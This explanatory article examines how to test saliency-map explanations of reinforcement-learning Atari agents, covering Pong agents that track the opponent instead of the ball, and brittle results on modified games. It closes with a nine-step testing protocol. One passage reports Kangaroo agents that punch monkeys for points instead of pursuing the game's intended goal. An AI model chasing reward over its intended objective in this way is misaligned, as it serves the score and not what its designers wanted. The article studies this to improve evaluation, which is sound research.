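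To separate a bad map from a narrow strategy, an experimenter has to measure the behaviour as well as the saliency.

| After the change | The behaviour continues | The behaviour stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The concept is still salient** | The claim survives this test | The concept still affects the network, but the claim about how the agent uses it is wrong or too broad |
| **The concept is no longer salient** | The behaviour doesn't depend on the concept, or the map is wrong | The map may be accurate, and the strategy is narrower than claimed |

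Atrey and colleagues report only the saliency for Breakout. Their test is evidence against the claim that the agent responds to tunnels in general, but it can't show whether the map was wrong. It also can't show what the agent of Greydanus and colleagues was doing, because that was a different network with a memory.

Huber and colleagues raise the related objection that a claim may fail because the map is faulty or because the person who made the claim misread a good map. Randomising the network's layers first can expose some faulty maps, but it can't show whether a person has misread a good one. Huber and colleagues also point out that the approach takes a lot of work, since people have to inspect maps by hand both to form the claims and to check them.

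### The opponent that Pong agents watch

An importance map can look reasonable and still support the wrong explanation of an agent's play. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes PPO agents trained on Pong that won by about 16 points on average, out of a possible 21. Importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, the agents could no longer return the ball and did about as well as random players.

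The explanation is that the opponent follows the ball. In a sample of play, the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball were 99.6% correlated. An agent can therefore find the ball's height by looking at the opponent's paddle. This may be easier than looking at the ball, because the ball flickers on screen.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered this from other agents they had trained, which make decisions with a readable decision tree, rather than from the maps. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. When they retrained these agents without information about the opponent, the new agents could play both versions of the game. This control shows that a player can win without seeing the opponent.

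Delfosse and colleagues do not name the method that produced their maps. They say only that the maps agree with the Grad-CAM maps in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019). Grad-CAM is a gradient method that weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by how strongly they affect the chosen action's score. So the result is not a direct test of Exp-Atari or SARFA, although the experiment would be easy to repeat with both.

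The maps correctly marked the opponent as something the agents needed. The mistake was to assume that the agents used each object as a person would. A map with three bright objects could come from an agent that tracks the ball and also watches its opponent, or from one that tracks the opponent *in order to* find the ball. Even a more accurate map of the same kind might look identical.

Hiding the opponent also has a weakness, because the agents had never seen a screen without one. Blüml and colleagues tested a less drastic change in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game easier, but a DQN agent went from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15, and a PPO agent went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. An IMPALA agent, which has a larger network, still won on average, but by 6 points instead of 9.

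These tests show that many agents need the opponent's movement, but they don't show that the agents ignore the ball. None of the tests hides the ball while the opponent moves normally. In that test, an agent that relied entirely on the opponent would still return most shots.

The results also bear on the kill shot, which Greydanus and colleagues suspected was a sign that their agent had overfitted to its opponent. Later agents did collapse when the opponent changed. But those agents had trained with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step, which makes it hard to carry out a precise memorised sequence. They failed because they depended on the opponent's paddle, which the 2018 map did not highlight. The general suspicion was reasonable, but the mechanism might have been quite different.

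### More games, and easier ones

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with up to four variations each. Most of the variations simplified the game, so if an agent's score drops on one of these, added difficulty can't be the reason. The table shows some average scores before and after a change.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
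| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

They also tested more than 120 people on one variation of each of 15 games. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 games and worse in two. Everyone played the original first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain why people coped with changes that reduced the agents' performance to almost nothing.

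The two Breakout results show why testing one colour change is not enough. The DQN agent played normally with red bricks, but the DQN agents in *Attention Trajectories* lost nearly all their score when the bricks changed colour. One row of bricks is already red in the original game, so an all-red wall may have been familiar to the agent.

A collapse in score can have more than one explanation. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points. Removing the monkeys therefore removes most of the points the agents had learned to collect. The agents' zero scores confirm that they weren't pursuing the intended goal, but don't show that they had misunderstood the screen.

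Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test in *JAXtari*. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They then trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and tested the agents on modified versions without further training. Performance fell in most of the modified games, including simplified ones and some in which only the appearance of objects had changed.

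JAXtari runs fast enough to train an agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. But its games are close copies, not exact ones, and agents trained on the originals don't transfer to them directly. HackAtari is therefore the better choice for testing an existing agent, and JAXtari for a study that trains new ones. (Maier and colleagues also call one of their emulators JAXTARI, but theirs runs the original game code.)

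The HackAtari and JAXtari results measure scores, so they don't show whether someone could have foreseen these failures from an Exp-Atari or SARFA map. To find out, a study would need to use both maps and modified games, as the brick-colour experiment did.

### A test protocol

The steps below combine the methods from these studies, using the Breakout tunnel as an example.

1. **Write down the claim and its best rival.** The claim might be that the bricks around a gap are salient because the agent recognises tunnels and steers the ball into them. The rival is that it has only learned to use a tunnel on the far left.
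2. **Find a change for which the two predict different behaviour.** Here, open identical gaps on the left, in the centre and on the right. Record the predictions before running anything.
3. **Add a control change.** Remove the same number of bricks but scatter the holes. If this disrupts the agent just as much, the problem is probably unfamiliar walls and not the position of the tunnel.
4. **Check that the changed game is a fair test.** Have a person play it, or train a new agent on it. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes the comparison ambiguous.
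5. **Change the game's state, not its pixels.** If the agent receives a stack of four frames, let it take four steps before recording anything, so that no old frames remain. If it has an LSTM, start a new game for each change, because Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated changes would interfere with the agent's memory.
6. **Measure the behaviour named in the claim.** For the tunnel, this is the share of returns that send the ball into the gap. The score alone could fall for many other reasons. Use at least three separately trained agents and about 30 games per agent and version, and report the spread as well as the average.
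7. **Compare the scores with random play.** Blüml and colleagues use the formula below, where *M* is the agent's score and *R* is a random player's score in the same version of the game.

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A random player scores about −20.7 in Pong. If it scores the same when the opponent freezes, the PPO agent's fall from 18 to −15 gives a performance change of −0.85, meaning the agent lost 85% of its advantage over random play. IMPALA's performance change is −0.10.

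8. **Draw the maps for both versions.** Keep the method, patch size and brightness scale the same, and average the raw saliency inside a box around the gap over many frames. For a claim about aiming, use a map of the policy and not the critic's map.
9. **Read the two results together, using the earlier table of outcomes.** If the ball goes into the gap wherever it is, the claim survives for those positions. If it only does so on the left, narrow the claim to tunnels on the left, however convincing the original map looked.
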